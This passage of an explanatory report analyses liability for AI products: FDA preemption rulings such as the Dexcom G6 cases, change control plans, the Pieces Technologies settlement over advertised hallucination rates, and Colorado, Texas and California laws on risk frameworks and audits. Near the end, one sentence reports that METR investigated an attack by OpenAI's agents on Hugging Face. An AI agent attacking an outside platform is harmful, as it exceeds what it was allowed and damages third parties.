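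The gap is narrow, though. The maker must have violated a federal requirement, but the patient can't sue over that violation alone, since enforcing federal law is the government's job. The same conduct must also breach a separate duty under state law. In March 2026 a New York court applied this test to a cochlear implant that allegedly short-circuited and left a child with impaired hearing and speech. The standard product liability claims failed, according to Reed Smith's *The Narrow Gap Is Not Wide Enough for Wieder* (2026). A month earlier, a Michigan court dismissed every claim over a spinal cord stimulator (Yeary, 2026).

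Device makers don't always win. In May 2026, a Maryland judge ruled against Nevro in a case over a device with premarket approval. *DiToto Is a Total Mess* (2026), by Reed Smith, a law firm that defends device makers, called the decision poorly reasoned.

New evidence of danger may not help the patient either. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held 7–2 in *Monsanto v. Durnell* that federal pesticide law blocks claims that a weedkiller's label should have carried a cancer warning (Hjelmaas, 2026, *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*). The plaintiff had argued that later research had made the approved label inadequate. Reed Smith's *More on Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* explains that the Court found this argument also conflicted with *Riegel*. If a patient claims that an approved AI device became less accurate as hospitals changed their scanners, the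 vendor will probably cite *Durnell*.

The shield covers only the device's maker. A patient can still sue a doctor who ignored an alarm or a hospital that installed the software badly. The SAFETY Act exempts buyers from suits after an attack, whereas a hospital that buys an approved device may become the only defendant left.

### The glucose monitor cases

The leading rulings on De Novo devices all concern one product, the Dexcom G6, a patch that measures blood glucose and warns diabetic patients when it gets too low. Katelyn Dickson alleged that hers gave no warning before her glucose dropped and she crashed her car at 65 miles per hour. She was pregnant, and the user guide said not to use the G6 during pregnancy, but her doctor had advised her to use it.

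In July 2024, Judge James Cain of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana held in *Dickson v. Dexcom Inc* that federal law preempted Dickson's claims. The FDA's special controls for this type of monitor set performance requirements for clinical studies and require the maker to report accuracy on the label for different glucose ranges. Cain considered those controls specific enough to count as federal requirements. Dickson did not allege that Dexcom had violated them, so a verdict for her would have imposed additional requirements. Tauber (2024), another lawyer on the defense blog, described the decision as the first of its kind for a De Novo device. Cain let Dickson rewrite her warning claim but dismissed the new version that September.

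Courts in California and Michigan have since sided with Dexcom. The Michigan ruling, from August 2026, is weak support for preemption. According to Hudson (2026), the judge dismissed the case because the patient had not shown that the court had jurisdiction over Dexcom, and discussed preemption only as a fallback ground, which the patient had barely contested.

Other courts have hesitated to find preemption. In 2021 a Georgia court could not decide whether federal law preempted claims about the same G6, because the FDA had not yet codified the special controls. In *Desch v. Merz*, the court found no preemption for a different De Novo device, because the controls in the FDA's review documents were not specific to it. Freeman Mathis & Gary's *A De Novo Look at the FDA's De Novo Classification Process* describes that ruling as dependent on the facts of the FDA's review. So a De Novo vendor's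 protection depends on how detailed its special controls are, and a general instruction to test the software may not be enough.

It is unclear whether any court has decided a preemption case about an injury caused by a device's AI. The G6 rulings are still a useful guide, because many AI devices have special controls too. For example, FDA's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage* (2020) assigned class II and special controls to software that flags urgent scans. If an AI device's controls specify how to test it but set no minimum accuracy, a patient could argue that the case is closer to *Desch* than to *Dickson*.

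Dexcom also had a contractual defense, because patients who set up the G6's phone app had to accept terms that sent disputes to private arbitration. The Michigan judge would have enforced those terms, but Cain refused because the consent screen mentioned only the app, not the patch. An AI vendor whose product has a patient app could try the same defense, but a patient whose scan is read by a hospital's software usually has no agreement with the vendor.

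### How many AI devices have the shield

Under current law, 21 of the 1,614 entries (1.3%) have a strong claim to preemption. If every De Novo device also qualified, the total would be 61 (3.8%). The FDA cautions that its list is not comprehensive, and one device can have several entries, but the proportions are stable. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counted 1,247 entries in July 2025, of which 96% had 510(k) clearance. Of the 367 entries added since, only five have premarket approval.

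The reasoning in *Dickson* could greatly increase the share, because special controls apply to a whole type of device, including later products that reach the market through 510(k). Tauber reports that a Utah court held in 2019 that special controls preempted claims about a 510(k) device. If other courts agreed, vendors of many of the 1,553 cleared devices could be protected from such claims. But Tauber acknowledges that the overwhelming majority of lower courts have read *Lohr* as ruling this out, so the theory is a poor basis for pricing a vendor's insurance.

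### When the model changes

The FDA evaluates a device at one point in time, and a maker that changes it significantly usually needs a new review. This works less well for software that its maker wants to retrain every few months, so in 2022 Congress authorized predetermined change control plans. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make and how it will assess each one, and the FDA reviews the plan with the original application. The maker can then make those changes without applying again. For a device with premarket approval, this is allowed only if the change is consistent with the plan and the device remains safe and effective.

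Suppose the stroke program has premarket approval and a plan that lets the vendor retrain it on images from new scanners. Each update must still catch at least 90% of the strokes in a fixed test set. One update catches 93%, and the vendor installs it. If that version misses a patient's stroke, the vendor can argue that the FDA approved this kind of change in advance, so the shield still applies. The patient could respond that the FDA never saw the new version's results. The vendor probably has the better argument, since the FDA reviewed the test and the threshold.

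The next update catches only 86%, but the vendor installs it anyway. This breaks a condition of the approval, which gives the patient the basis for a parallel claim if state law imposes a matching duty. The plan protects the vendor while it complies, but the patient's lawyer can also use the plan as a written benchmark. If the program had only 510(k) clearance, the plan would save the vendor some applications but add no immunity under *Lohr*.

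Few companies appear to use change control plans so far. Laurent cites research that found low adoption among AI devices authorized between 2023 and 2025. But the FDA is encouraging them. In April 2026 it refused a petition for Harrison.ai, a radiology software company, to exempt some radiology AI from 510(k) review, and suggested the plans instead. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* quotes the agency as writing that an earlier clearance "may not reflect that a manufacturer is proficient" in the processes used to develop that device, let alone those that future devices would need. The FDA was unwilling to infer from one product that a company's next product would be safe. A buyer makes that kind of inference when it treats a certificate as proof of a good product.

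### Should approval end the lawsuit?

Supporters of preemption argue that a jury is badly placed to redo the FDA's work. The agency weighs a device's benefits for all patients against its risks, while a jury sees one injured person and not the people the device helped. In the stroke example, a lower alarm threshold would catch more bleeds but send more healthy patients for unnecessary tests. A jury in one state might award damages because the threshold was too high, and a jury in another because it was too low. Winston & Strawn's *District Court Recognizes Loper Bright Does Not Undermine Basis for Express Preemption* also argues that verdicts under 50 states' laws would defeat Congress's aim of uniform national rules.

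The main objection is that injured patients may get nothing. Justice Ginsburg, the lone dissenter in *Riegel*, pointed out that the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device linked to serious infections and several deaths, had led to more than 500 lawsuits before Congress passed the 1976 law. She doubted that Congress had responded to a dangerous device by taking away patients' right to compensation without saying so. Lawsuits can also uncover internal records that the FDA never received.

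The argument for expert review is persuasive for a device that went through clinical investigations and an outside panel, but much less so for software that the FDA compared with older software. Laurent cites a study that found only three of 1,357 AI devices had been evaluated for outcomes that matter to patients, such as death or hospital readmission. On that evidence, the distinction in *Lohr* is sensible for AI. Even a thorough FDA review determines only whether a device should be on the market. Someone still has to pay for the injuries that a good device causes, and the 1976 law set up no fund for them.

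### Pieces Technologies and its error rate

Much hospital software never goes through any of the three routes, because the legal definition of a device excludes administrative programs, electronic patient records and some tools that advise doctors. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA did not appear to have authorized any device based on generative AI as of June 2026. Vendors of such software can't claim preemption based on FDA approval, and their buyers have no FDA review to rely on.

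Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells generative AI that drafts summaries of patients' conditions and treatment. At least four major Texas hospitals used it. Pieces advertised a "critical" hallucination rate below 0.001% and a "severe" hallucination rate below 1 in 100,000, which are the same rate. The Texas attorney general alleged that these figures were probably inaccurate and may have violated the state's law on deceptive trade practices. Pieces settled in September 2024.

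The figures mean little unless the reader knows what Pieces counted. The company had announced that its software had written more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. If the advertised rate was per summary, fewer than 54 of them contained a severe error. If it was per statement and each summary had 20 statements, the summaries could have contained more than 1,000 severe errors. A hospital would also need to know who decided which errors were severe.

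Under the settlement, when Pieces advertises such a metric, it must clearly disclose what the metric means. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* explains that Pieces can instead have an outside auditor substantiate its claims. That audit would at least concern the product's measured errors, which an ISO/IEC 42001 audit does not test.

Pieces denied wrongdoing and said its rate was accurate, and the settlement didn't establish the true figure. The company told HIPAA Journal that the terms last five years but the attorney general can end them after one year on request. State law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024), but Pieces said the settlement was not financial. The main burden on Pieces was therefore the duty to explain its numbers, which a hospital could have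 required in its contract.

### A certificate for the hospital

The Joint Commission, a private body that sets standards for American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit founded by clinicians, announced in June 2025 that they would jointly develop an AI safety certification for hospitals. The Joint Commission has since launched the Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare certification. It is voluntary and also open to hospitals that the Joint Commission doesn't otherwise accredit.

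According to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*, the certification covers five areas:

- governance
- data management
- reducing risk and bias
- monitoring and validating safety, performance and responsible use
- transparency, education and training

The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman notes that the certification does not evaluate individual AI products or decide which uses are appropriate. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same limits, but this certification examines the hospital that uses the AI. A vendor does not become certified when a certified hospital uses its software.

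The published announcements don't appear to claim that the certification has any legal effect. The guidance behind it is also non-binding, according to Yoo, Ratican and colleagues in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*. If a patient sued a certified hospital, the hospital could still offer the certificate as evidence of care. This would carry some weight because a hospital's negligence often lies in how it supervised a tool. But the patient could also ask for the monitoring records, which might show that staff knew the software was missing strokes.

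In July 2026, Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital network, announced that it was the first health system to earn the certification. It told patients that the certification reviews how the network manages AI safety, oversight, privacy, transparency and staff training, and that they can ask their care team how AI may support their care. Both statements fit what the Joint Commission checks.

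## Colorado and Texas defenses for following a risk framework

Colorado and Texas each passed a law that gives companies a legal defense for following a recognized framework for managing AI risks. Colorado repealed its law, apparently before any company had used the defense. The Texas law, in force since January 2026, protects vendors only when the state attorney general sues, and in fewer situations than some summaries suggest. No statute appears to give the Joint Commission's hospital certificate any special weight in court.

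### The NIST framework

Both laws refer to voluntary guidance from NIST. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, released in January 2023, divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A company assigns responsibilities, works out whom its AI could harm, measures those risks and acts on them. In July 2024 NIST added a Generative AI Profile for risks particular to systems that generate content. A companion playbook offers practical suggestions, and NIST says organizations can use as many or as few as suit them.

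The NIST framework is too flexible to have a pass mark. NIST also states that it doesn't certify IT systems or products, although it validates some security modules that accredited laboratories have tested. A vendor that calls its AI "NIST certified" is therefore claiming a certification that NIST doesn't issue. Modulos, a compliance vendor, says on its page *NIST AI RMF* that people who advertise such a certification are referring to private training certificates. A private firm can still give its own opinion that a company follows the framework, as Coalfire did for Workday.

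### Colorado's 2024 defense

In May 2024 Colorado became the first state with a comprehensive AI law, SB 24-205. It covered "high-risk" systems that make, or are a substantial factor in, important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job or a loan. It required developers, who make or sell these systems, and deployers, who use them, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

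The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) gave developers a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care if they met the act's requirements and any rules the attorney general added, but they could not get the presumption by holding a certificate.

Certificates mattered more for a separate affirmative defense, which had two conditions. The company had to discover and cure the violation through feedback, adversarial testing (red teaming) or an internal review. It also had to be following a recognized risk framework. IRMI, an insurance publisher, lists the options:

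- the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001
- another recognized framework at least about as strict as the act
- any framework the attorney general designated

The first option joins the two documents with "and", so a vendor that had only an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate might not have qualified. The vendor also had to prove that it met the conditions. A certified vendor that learned of the discrimination from the attorney general had no defense, because it hadn't discovered the problem itself. Cloud Security Alliance's *Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act Passes with Affirmative Defense Provision* incorrectly describes the defense as available to companies that comply with a framework "or" promptly remedy violations, when the defense required both.

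The presumption and the defense applied only when the attorney general sued, so they would not have helped against a rejected job applicant who sued under an ordinary discrimination law.

Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026. The 2024 act, which the legislature had already delayed, was due to take effect on June 30. Because SB 26-189 takes effect only on January 1, 2027, the old act may technically have been in force since June 30, though this probably made no practical difference. The AI company xAI had sued to block the act. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), a federal court had ordered the attorney general not to enforce it, or any replacement passed that session, over violations that occur before the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction or in the 14 days after. Colorado's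 safe harbor was a defense against suits by the attorney general, so a vendor that got certified mainly to qualify for it gained little protection.

### What Colorado enacted instead

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops the duty of reasonable care and the defenses that went with it. It covers software that has more than a trivial influence on decisions about jobs, education, housing, loans, insurance, health care or essential government services.

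Vendors must give customers instructions for monitoring the software and a description of its intended uses, the types of data it was trained on, and its known limitations. They must also report significant updates. A buyer will learn more about the product from these documents than from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, although the law doesn't expressly require vendors to disclose error rates or the results of bias tests.

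The customer must tell people that it uses the software. If a decision goes against someone, the customer has 30 days to explain the software's role in it. That person can ask to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, have a human reconsider the decision.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, a company generally gets 60 days to fix a violation if the attorney general thinks a fix is possible and the company didn't break the law knowingly or repeatedly. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) describes this period as the replacement for the old defenses. A company doesn't need to follow a framework or hold a certificate to get the 60 days.

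Complying with SB 26-189 is no defense under any other law. The statute also preserves existing claims, including product liability.

When someone sues under Colorado's discrimination laws over a decision that a vendor's software influenced, the court must divide fault between the vendor and its customer. Suppose an employer in Denver uses the software to rank job applicants, and a court awards $1 million to older people whom the employer rejected. The court finds the vendor 70% at fault because its model gave lower scores to applicants with long careers, and the employer 30% at fault because its recruiters ignored a warning about this. The vendor's share is $700,000 and the employer's is $300,000.

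The vendor is liable under this section only if the employer used the tool in a way that the vendor intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or agreed to by contract. Sales material can therefore determine whether the vendor is liable. If the vendor sold the tool only for scheduling interviews and the employer used it to reject people, the vendor could deny liability, but a sales slide that recommended using the tool to "narrow the field" would weaken that argument. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) advises companies to define the AI's activities clearly in their contracts. The vendor now has a reason to list few uses, even though the buyer should want the contract to cover every use it has in mind.

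Goodwin expects companies to keep using governance frameworks to show they took reasonable care. That could help when a court divides the blame, because the court would compare what each company did. But the vendor in the example would benefit more from records showing that it had tested the model on older applicants and warned the employer about the results.

### Promises that no longer work in Colorado

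SB 26-189 also voids an indemnity clause to the extent that it protects a developer or deployer from damages for its own violation of Colorado's discrimination laws. This supports Holland & Knight's (2026) reading that the rule covers a party's own discriminatory acts. Other firms describe the rule more broadly. Shook, Hardy & Bacon, writing just before the governor signed the bill, described it as covering liability for violations of the new law, and Goodwin writes that the law "voids indemnification clauses" without listing any exceptions.

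| Promise in the contract | Effect of SB 26-189 |
|---|---|
| The vendor will pay the employer's $300,000 share | Void |
| The employer will pay the vendor's $700,000 share | Void, because the vendor sold the tool for ranking applicants |
| The employer will cover the vendor if it uses the tool for something the vendor never advertised or agreed to | Still allowed if the vendor made the required disclosures |
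| The vendor will cover copyright claims | Unaffected |

If a vendor tells a Colorado employer that its tool is certified and promises to pay if the tool gets the employer sued for discrimination, the state's courts won't enforce that promise for the employer's own share of the fault. They also won't enforce a contract that makes customers cover all claims against the vendor for the vendor's own share.

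A vendor could instead warrant that its tool met a stated selection ratio in a named test. If the warranty was false and the employer sued, the vendor might argue that paying the employer's discrimination damages would have "the effect of indemnifying" the employer, which the statute also forbids. The employer would have a stronger claim if it sought only a refund. Both companies can still buy insurance, which the statute expressly allows.

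### What the Texas law protects

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on January 1, 2026. Most of its rules for private companies concern their intent. For example, companies may not build or use AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, or in a way that intentionally encourages suicide or crime. A disparate impact alone does not prove intent, so a hiring tool that accidentally screened out older people would not violate the discrimination rule. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill*, the act does not protect job applicants at all.

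Texas's protections are in § 552.105 of the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025). Subsection (c) presumes that a person "used reasonable care as required under this chapter". It sets no conditions, so a company with no certificate, framework or safety staff gets the same presumption as a certified one. The presumption may also have little effect, because the chapter's prohibitions for private companies depend on intent and don't set a general duty of care.

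Subsection (e)(2) is more useful to vendors. Under it, a defendant "may not be found liable" if it discovers a violation in one of four ways, only one of which involves a framework.

| How the vendor learns of the violation | Protected? | Does it need a framework? |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback from a customer or someone else | Yes | No |
| Testing, including adversarial testing | Yes | No |
| Following a state agency's guidelines | Yes | No |
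| Internal review | Yes, if it substantially complies with a recognized framework | Yes |
| A notice from the attorney general | Probably not | A framework probably wouldn't help |

The framework can be the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another nationally or internationally recognized framework. ISO/IEC 42001 should qualify. The defense requires substantial compliance, and the law doesn't mention certificates, so an uncertified company could prove compliance in other ways. A company that follows the NIST profile will need to watch for new versions, since NIST is already revising the main framework.

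DLA Piper's *Texas adopts the Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025) lists substantial compliance with a risk framework as a safe harbor alongside discovering a violation through testing, which suggests that compliance alone is enough. Modulos similarly says that alignment with the NIST framework "supports a defence" in Texas, without mentioning discovery. Shook, Hardy & Bacon reads the law more narrowly, treating compliance only as a condition of the internal-review route.

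The awkward drafting explains some of the disagreement. Paragraph (D) completes a sentence that starts "the defendant discovers a violation of this chapter through". It begins with "if the defendant substantially complies", names the frameworks, and only then adds "an internal review process". Read as a whole, the sentence describes a defendant that discovers the violation through its internal review, though a vendor could argue that the "if" makes compliance a defense in its own right. DLA Piper's reading makes the words "an internal review process" redundant. It would also let a company that deliberately discriminated escape a penalty because the rest of its AI program was in good order. The narrower reading is much stronger, and a vendor shouldn't promise customers a broader defense unless a Texas court recognizes one.

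### One violation, discovered in two ways

Suppose a Houston company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate sells software that screens rental applications. To please a large landlord, a product manager secretly adds a rule that rejects anyone born outside the United States, and the software turns down 20 people because of it. Suppose also that the manager's intent counts as the company's.

In the first version, two of the renters complain through the attorney general's website. The attorney general can then demand information from the company, including its performance metrics and any known limitations. The company's certificate contains neither. After the investigation, the attorney general sends the company a notice of violation.

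The certificate gives the company no defense at this point, because the company didn't discover the rule through its own review. Its lawyers might argue that the attorney general's notice was itself "feedback" from someone "who believes a violation has occurred". A court would probably reject this argument, because the attorney general has to send a notice before every suit, and no company could ever be penalized if the notice counted as feedback.

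The company's best protection is the 60-day cure period, which an uncertified competitor would get too. If the company removes the rule, documents the fix, changes its policies and confirms all this in writing, the attorney general can't sue. But the attorney general might argue that deleting the rule does nothing for people who have already lost an apartment. If a court found that the violations couldn't be cured and counted each rejection separately, the penalty would be between $1.6 million and $4 million.

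In the second version, the company finds the rule during a quarterly internal review, before anyone complains. The certificate is then useful evidence that the company substantially complies with a recognized framework. The attorney general could reply that the auditor checked only samples, perhaps a year earlier. If the company wins that argument, it owes no penalty, even if the violations could not be cured.

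If a tester had found the rule by submitting fake applications, the company would have had the same defense without any framework. The certificate therefore matters mainly when an internal review finds a violation that the company can't cure in time. That is a small benefit for the cost of an audit, though a company that reviews its software regularly has other reasons to do so.

Colorado's defense expressly required the company to fix what it found, but the Texas defense doesn't. A company that found the rule and left it running could claim protection under the literal wording of the Texas defense, but a court might well treat each later rejection as a new violation.

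### Private lawsuits in Texas

The rejected renters can't sue under the Texas act. Under section 552.101, the attorney general has almost exclusive power to enforce the act, and the chapter provides no basis for a private suit over a violation of "this chapter or any other law". The renters could still sue under federal housing law, which has its own ban on discrimination.

The defense in subsection (e) doesn't appear to apply to an ordinary negligence claim either. It protects a defendant "in an action under this section", meaning a suit by the attorney general for penalties or an injunction. The presumption in subsection (c) isn't limited to those suits, but it covers only the care required "under this chapter". If the forklift accident had happened in Texas, the vendor couldn't use either provision to defeat the injured worker's claim.

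The phrase "or any other law" probably doesn't bar private suits about AI, though a vendor might argue that it does. The sentence limits what the chapter itself provides and doesn't cancel rights that people already have. But if an injured person cited a violation of this chapter as proof of negligence, the vendor could use the phrase to argue that the chapter provides no basis for doing so.

Texas offers broader protection to companies it admits to a testing program, or "sandbox", for up to 36 months. The attorney general can't pursue them for breaking rules that the program waives during the test. In return, they must report every quarter on how their AI performs and what consumers say about it. But Shook, Hardy & Bacon warns that they still have to watch for Texas laws that allow private suits.

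## California's SB 813, from immunity to evidence

In March 2025, California state senator Jerry McNerney proposed a bill, SB 813, under which a private certificate would defeat almost any injury claim over an AI product. Neither Colorado's repealed defense nor the one in Texas would stop an injured person from suing a vendor. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026, it no longer included the certificate or the immunity. The law makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a suit over harm, which is close to the rule most courts already follow.

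### Certification as a complete defense

In March 2025, McNerney replaced the text of SB 813, originally a bill about occupational therapists' patient records, with a proposal for private AI safety certification. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 813* (2025), the state attorney general would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for three years at a time to check that AI developers took "heightened care" to prevent injuries and property damage. Each organization would write its own plan, including how long a certificate lasted and which updates required a new one. The attorney general could not modify the plan.

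In return, a defendant would have an affirmative defense to claims for personal injury or property damage if the product was certified when the injury happened. The only exception would be for intentional misconduct. The defense would not cover purely financial losses, such as the profits the logistics firm lost when its rebooking agent failed.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), an analysis for the bill's first hearing, concluded that the defense would protect any party, including businesses that used the developer's product. The wording was so broad that a certifier sued for careless work could arguably have cited its own certificate.

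### Why supporters offered immunity

Certification was voluntary, so companies needed a reason to pay for an audit and let outsiders inspect their products. In *McNerney Introduces Bill to Establish Safety Standards for Artificial Intelligence*, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office promised "certain legal protections" to developers that met the standards. Supporters also expected private experts to update those standards faster than a legislature could.

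The bill's sponsor, the outside group that promoted it, was the AI nonprofit Fathom. Its co-founder Andrew Freedman told Axios' *Bill spotlight* that the model would not remove all risk but would create "less risk than the industry standard". Under the model, participating companies would take more care than their competitors, and the state would reduce their legal exposure.

The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, a commentary from a free-market think tank, favored the bill because it rewarded early precautions instead of leaving lawsuits to set the rules. But it warned that California's certifiers could gain coercive powers over time, as FINRA had. FINRA, a private body that oversees American stockbrokers, grew out of voluntary associations. In 2024 a federal appeals court limited its power to expel a brokerage without government oversight.

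Supporters were responding to a real problem. A developer that takes more care than any competitor can still spend millions of dollars defending itself, and a jury may decide that it should have done more. Evidence of an audit might help the developer at trial, but it wouldn't prevent one. Defenders of FDA preemption make a similar argument, although in that case a federal agency has reviewed the device.

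### Why the Senate Judiciary Committee objected

The California Senate Judiciary Committee called the defense "near total immunity". It argued that a certified developer would have little financial reason to look for new dangers, and that a business using the product might avoid investigating because what it learned could make its conduct look intentional. The committee also expected certifiers to compete for clients by lowering their standards. The worst penalty a bad certifier faced was losing its designation.

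This concern was more pressing because Fathom was asking the state to give legal force to certificates that it hoped to issue itself. It told the committee that probably only a handful of organizations were qualified to become certifiers, and that it was one of them. The attorney general would have had to designate at least one certifier. Fathom's arguments could still be right, but the bill needed strong rules on independence and instead left each certifier to audit its own board and funding.

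Three consumer and technology groups gave the example of an armed AI drone that accidentally shoots down a passenger plane. The developer would have owed nothing for the deaths as long as the drone was still certified, even if the certifier had begun to withdraw the certificate.

Business groups opposed the bill too, though their members stood to gain from the immunity. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm" lacked objective definitions, and that the attorney general's office was the wrong place to look for technical expertise. TechNet, a technology trade group, wanted California to use existing bodies such as ISO and ANSI.

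The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, argued that courts could already consider a certifier's standards. A company could cite its compliance with good standards as proof of care, they said, but victims should not lose their rights because of poor ones.

This objection is persuasive because a company that meets a demanding standard should win most negligence suits anyway. Immunity would have changed the outcome mainly when the standard was too low or the company became careless after certification. It would also have saved careful companies legal costs and protected them from strict liability, where care is no defense. But a cap on damages could have given companies some of that protection and still left victims some compensation.

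### How the protection shrank

McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption, and the committee approved the bill 10–0 on April 29, 2025. Under the new version, described in the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), a court would presume that the developer of a certified product had taken reasonable care until someone introduced admissible evidence that the court found contrary to the presumption. The presumption would not cover businesses that used the product.

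This presumption was weaker than one the claimant has to disprove. Anyone suing for negligence must offer evidence of carelessness anyway, and that evidence could have overcome the presumption. The presumption would have been irrelevant in a strict liability claim.

The appropriations committee held the bill on May 23, 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), and the bill did not move again that year. Freedman told Axios that Fathom would bring back a refined version with a different type of legal protection. The January 2026 version contained no special protection. TechNet objected that the bill now lacked "clear incentives" in a letter quoted by the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026).

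| Version | Who would check the AI | Effect on an injury suit |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Private certifiers chosen by the attorney general | Complete defense, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | The same certifiers | Weak presumption that the developer took care |
| January 2026 | Private verifiers chosen by a new state commission | None stated |
| July 2026 | Auditors applying the commission's standards | The audit is evidence |
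| Signed law | Auditors, some of them designated by the state | The audit is evidence |

In June 2026 McNerney amended the bill so that the commission would write two sets of standards. A minimum standard would show whether a product met state law. An advanced standard would require a product to go substantially beyond the law and achieve "demonstrable outcomes" for safety and reliability. Auditors would consider, among other things, whether the remaining risk was appropriate for the product's purpose and the people it affected.

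The evidence clause entered the bill as an amendment at the July 1 hearing, in response to comments from interested groups (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission*, 2026). The Chamber of Commerce still objected, this time arguing that seven commissioners could not know enough to oversee standards for health care, banking, transport and every other use of AI.

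McNerney removed the commission and both sets of standards on August 24, possibly in part because of cost. Legislative staff had estimated that the commission would need tens of millions of dollars in ongoing funding, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which collects the bill's versions and analyses. The amendment made the bill easier to pass, and the Assembly approved it 67–6 six days later. But buyers lost the advanced standard, which would have been the most informative part about a product because it was about results.

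### What California enacted

The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires California's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria for "independent verification organizations" by January 1, 2028. These are AI auditors designated by the state for their demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must also write procedures for suspending a designation, for example over a conflict of interest or a false statement in an audit report.

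Companies can sell AI in California without hiring one of these organizations or having any audit. The agency must state on its website that publishing the criteria does not endorse any AI product. The law doesn't require vendors to repeat this statement in their advertising, so a buyer who reads "audited by a California-designated verifier" may assume the state approved the software.

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, the same week. It creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026). A buyer could use the register to check whether an auditor is enrolled, but designation under SB 813 is a separate step that depends on expertise in assessing AI risks. An earlier version of SB 813 would have taken effect only if AB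 1405 did, but the final text drops that condition.

The company being assessed may pay the verifier at reasonable market rates, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. The August 24 version of the bill had barred the verifier from any financial dependence on that company. Two days later, McNerney replaced that ban with the payment rule and a requirement to keep financial relationships from affecting the verifier's judgment.

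The rule prevents the most obvious abuse, a fee payable only if the product passes, but it leaves the incentive to please a client who may come back next year. The agency could still treat heavy reliance on one client as a conflict of interest.

Verifiers may also need resources that only the developer can provide. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR used about $400,000 worth of free OpenAI credits to investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Without the credits, METR might have had to narrow its investigation. The agency will have to decide how verifiers should handle and disclose such help.

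SB 813 defines a "covered AI audit" as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. Such an audit could reveal as little about a product's performance as an ISO/IEC 42001 audit does.

Anthropic supported the bill because it expected verifiers to do more than audit internal controls. In a letter quoted by CalMatters, it wrote that verifiers had the expertise to carry out technical assessments of the models themselves. The law allows such assessments but sets no test that a model must pass. Verifiers must send the state annual summaries of their methods, but not each product's results, so a buyer will have to ask the vendor for the full report.

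### One lawsuit under three versions

The California Senate Judiciary Committee imagined a company that installs AI software in its fleet of self-driving cars despite noticing serious safety problems, and one of the cars then kills a pedestrian. Suppose a certifier approved the software in January. By June, the fleet company has recorded 40 near misses with pedestrians at night and reported them to the developer, but neither company acts. In July, a car kills a pedestrian, and her family sues both companies for $10 million.

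| Version | What the family must prove | What the jury hears about the label |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Intentional misconduct | Probably nothing, because the judge would end a negligence case before trial |
| May 2025 | Negligence or a defect, after overcoming the presumption if it sues the developer for negligence | That a certifier approved the software |
| Signed law | Negligence or a defect | That an audit took place, and what it covered |

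Under the March 2025 version, both companies would only have to show that the certificate was valid on the day of the accident. The ignored reports are strong evidence of negligence, and perhaps of recklessness, but they don't show that anyone meant to hurt a pedestrian, so the family would probably get nothing. If the certifier had withdrawn its certificate the day before, the family could have sued both companies for the full $10 million, even though the car would have been just as dangerous.

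Under the May 2025 version, the fleet company would have had no special protection. The developer would have started with a presumption in its favor, but the 40 reports would almost certainly have overcome it.

The signed law doesn't provide for certificates, so suppose the developer had an audit in January instead. The developer could tell the jury that an outside auditor had examined its safety controls. The family could reply that the auditor finished before the near misses, or never checked how well the software detected people at night. If the audit report had recommended better night testing, the family would want the jury to read it. The fleet company could say that it trusted the developer's audit, but its own staff had recorded the near misses.

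The family has to prove its case on all the evidence, as it would have before SB 813, but it does not have to disprove the audit. A jury that believed the January audit was thorough might still find both companies negligent for what they did in June.

### What the evidence clause changes

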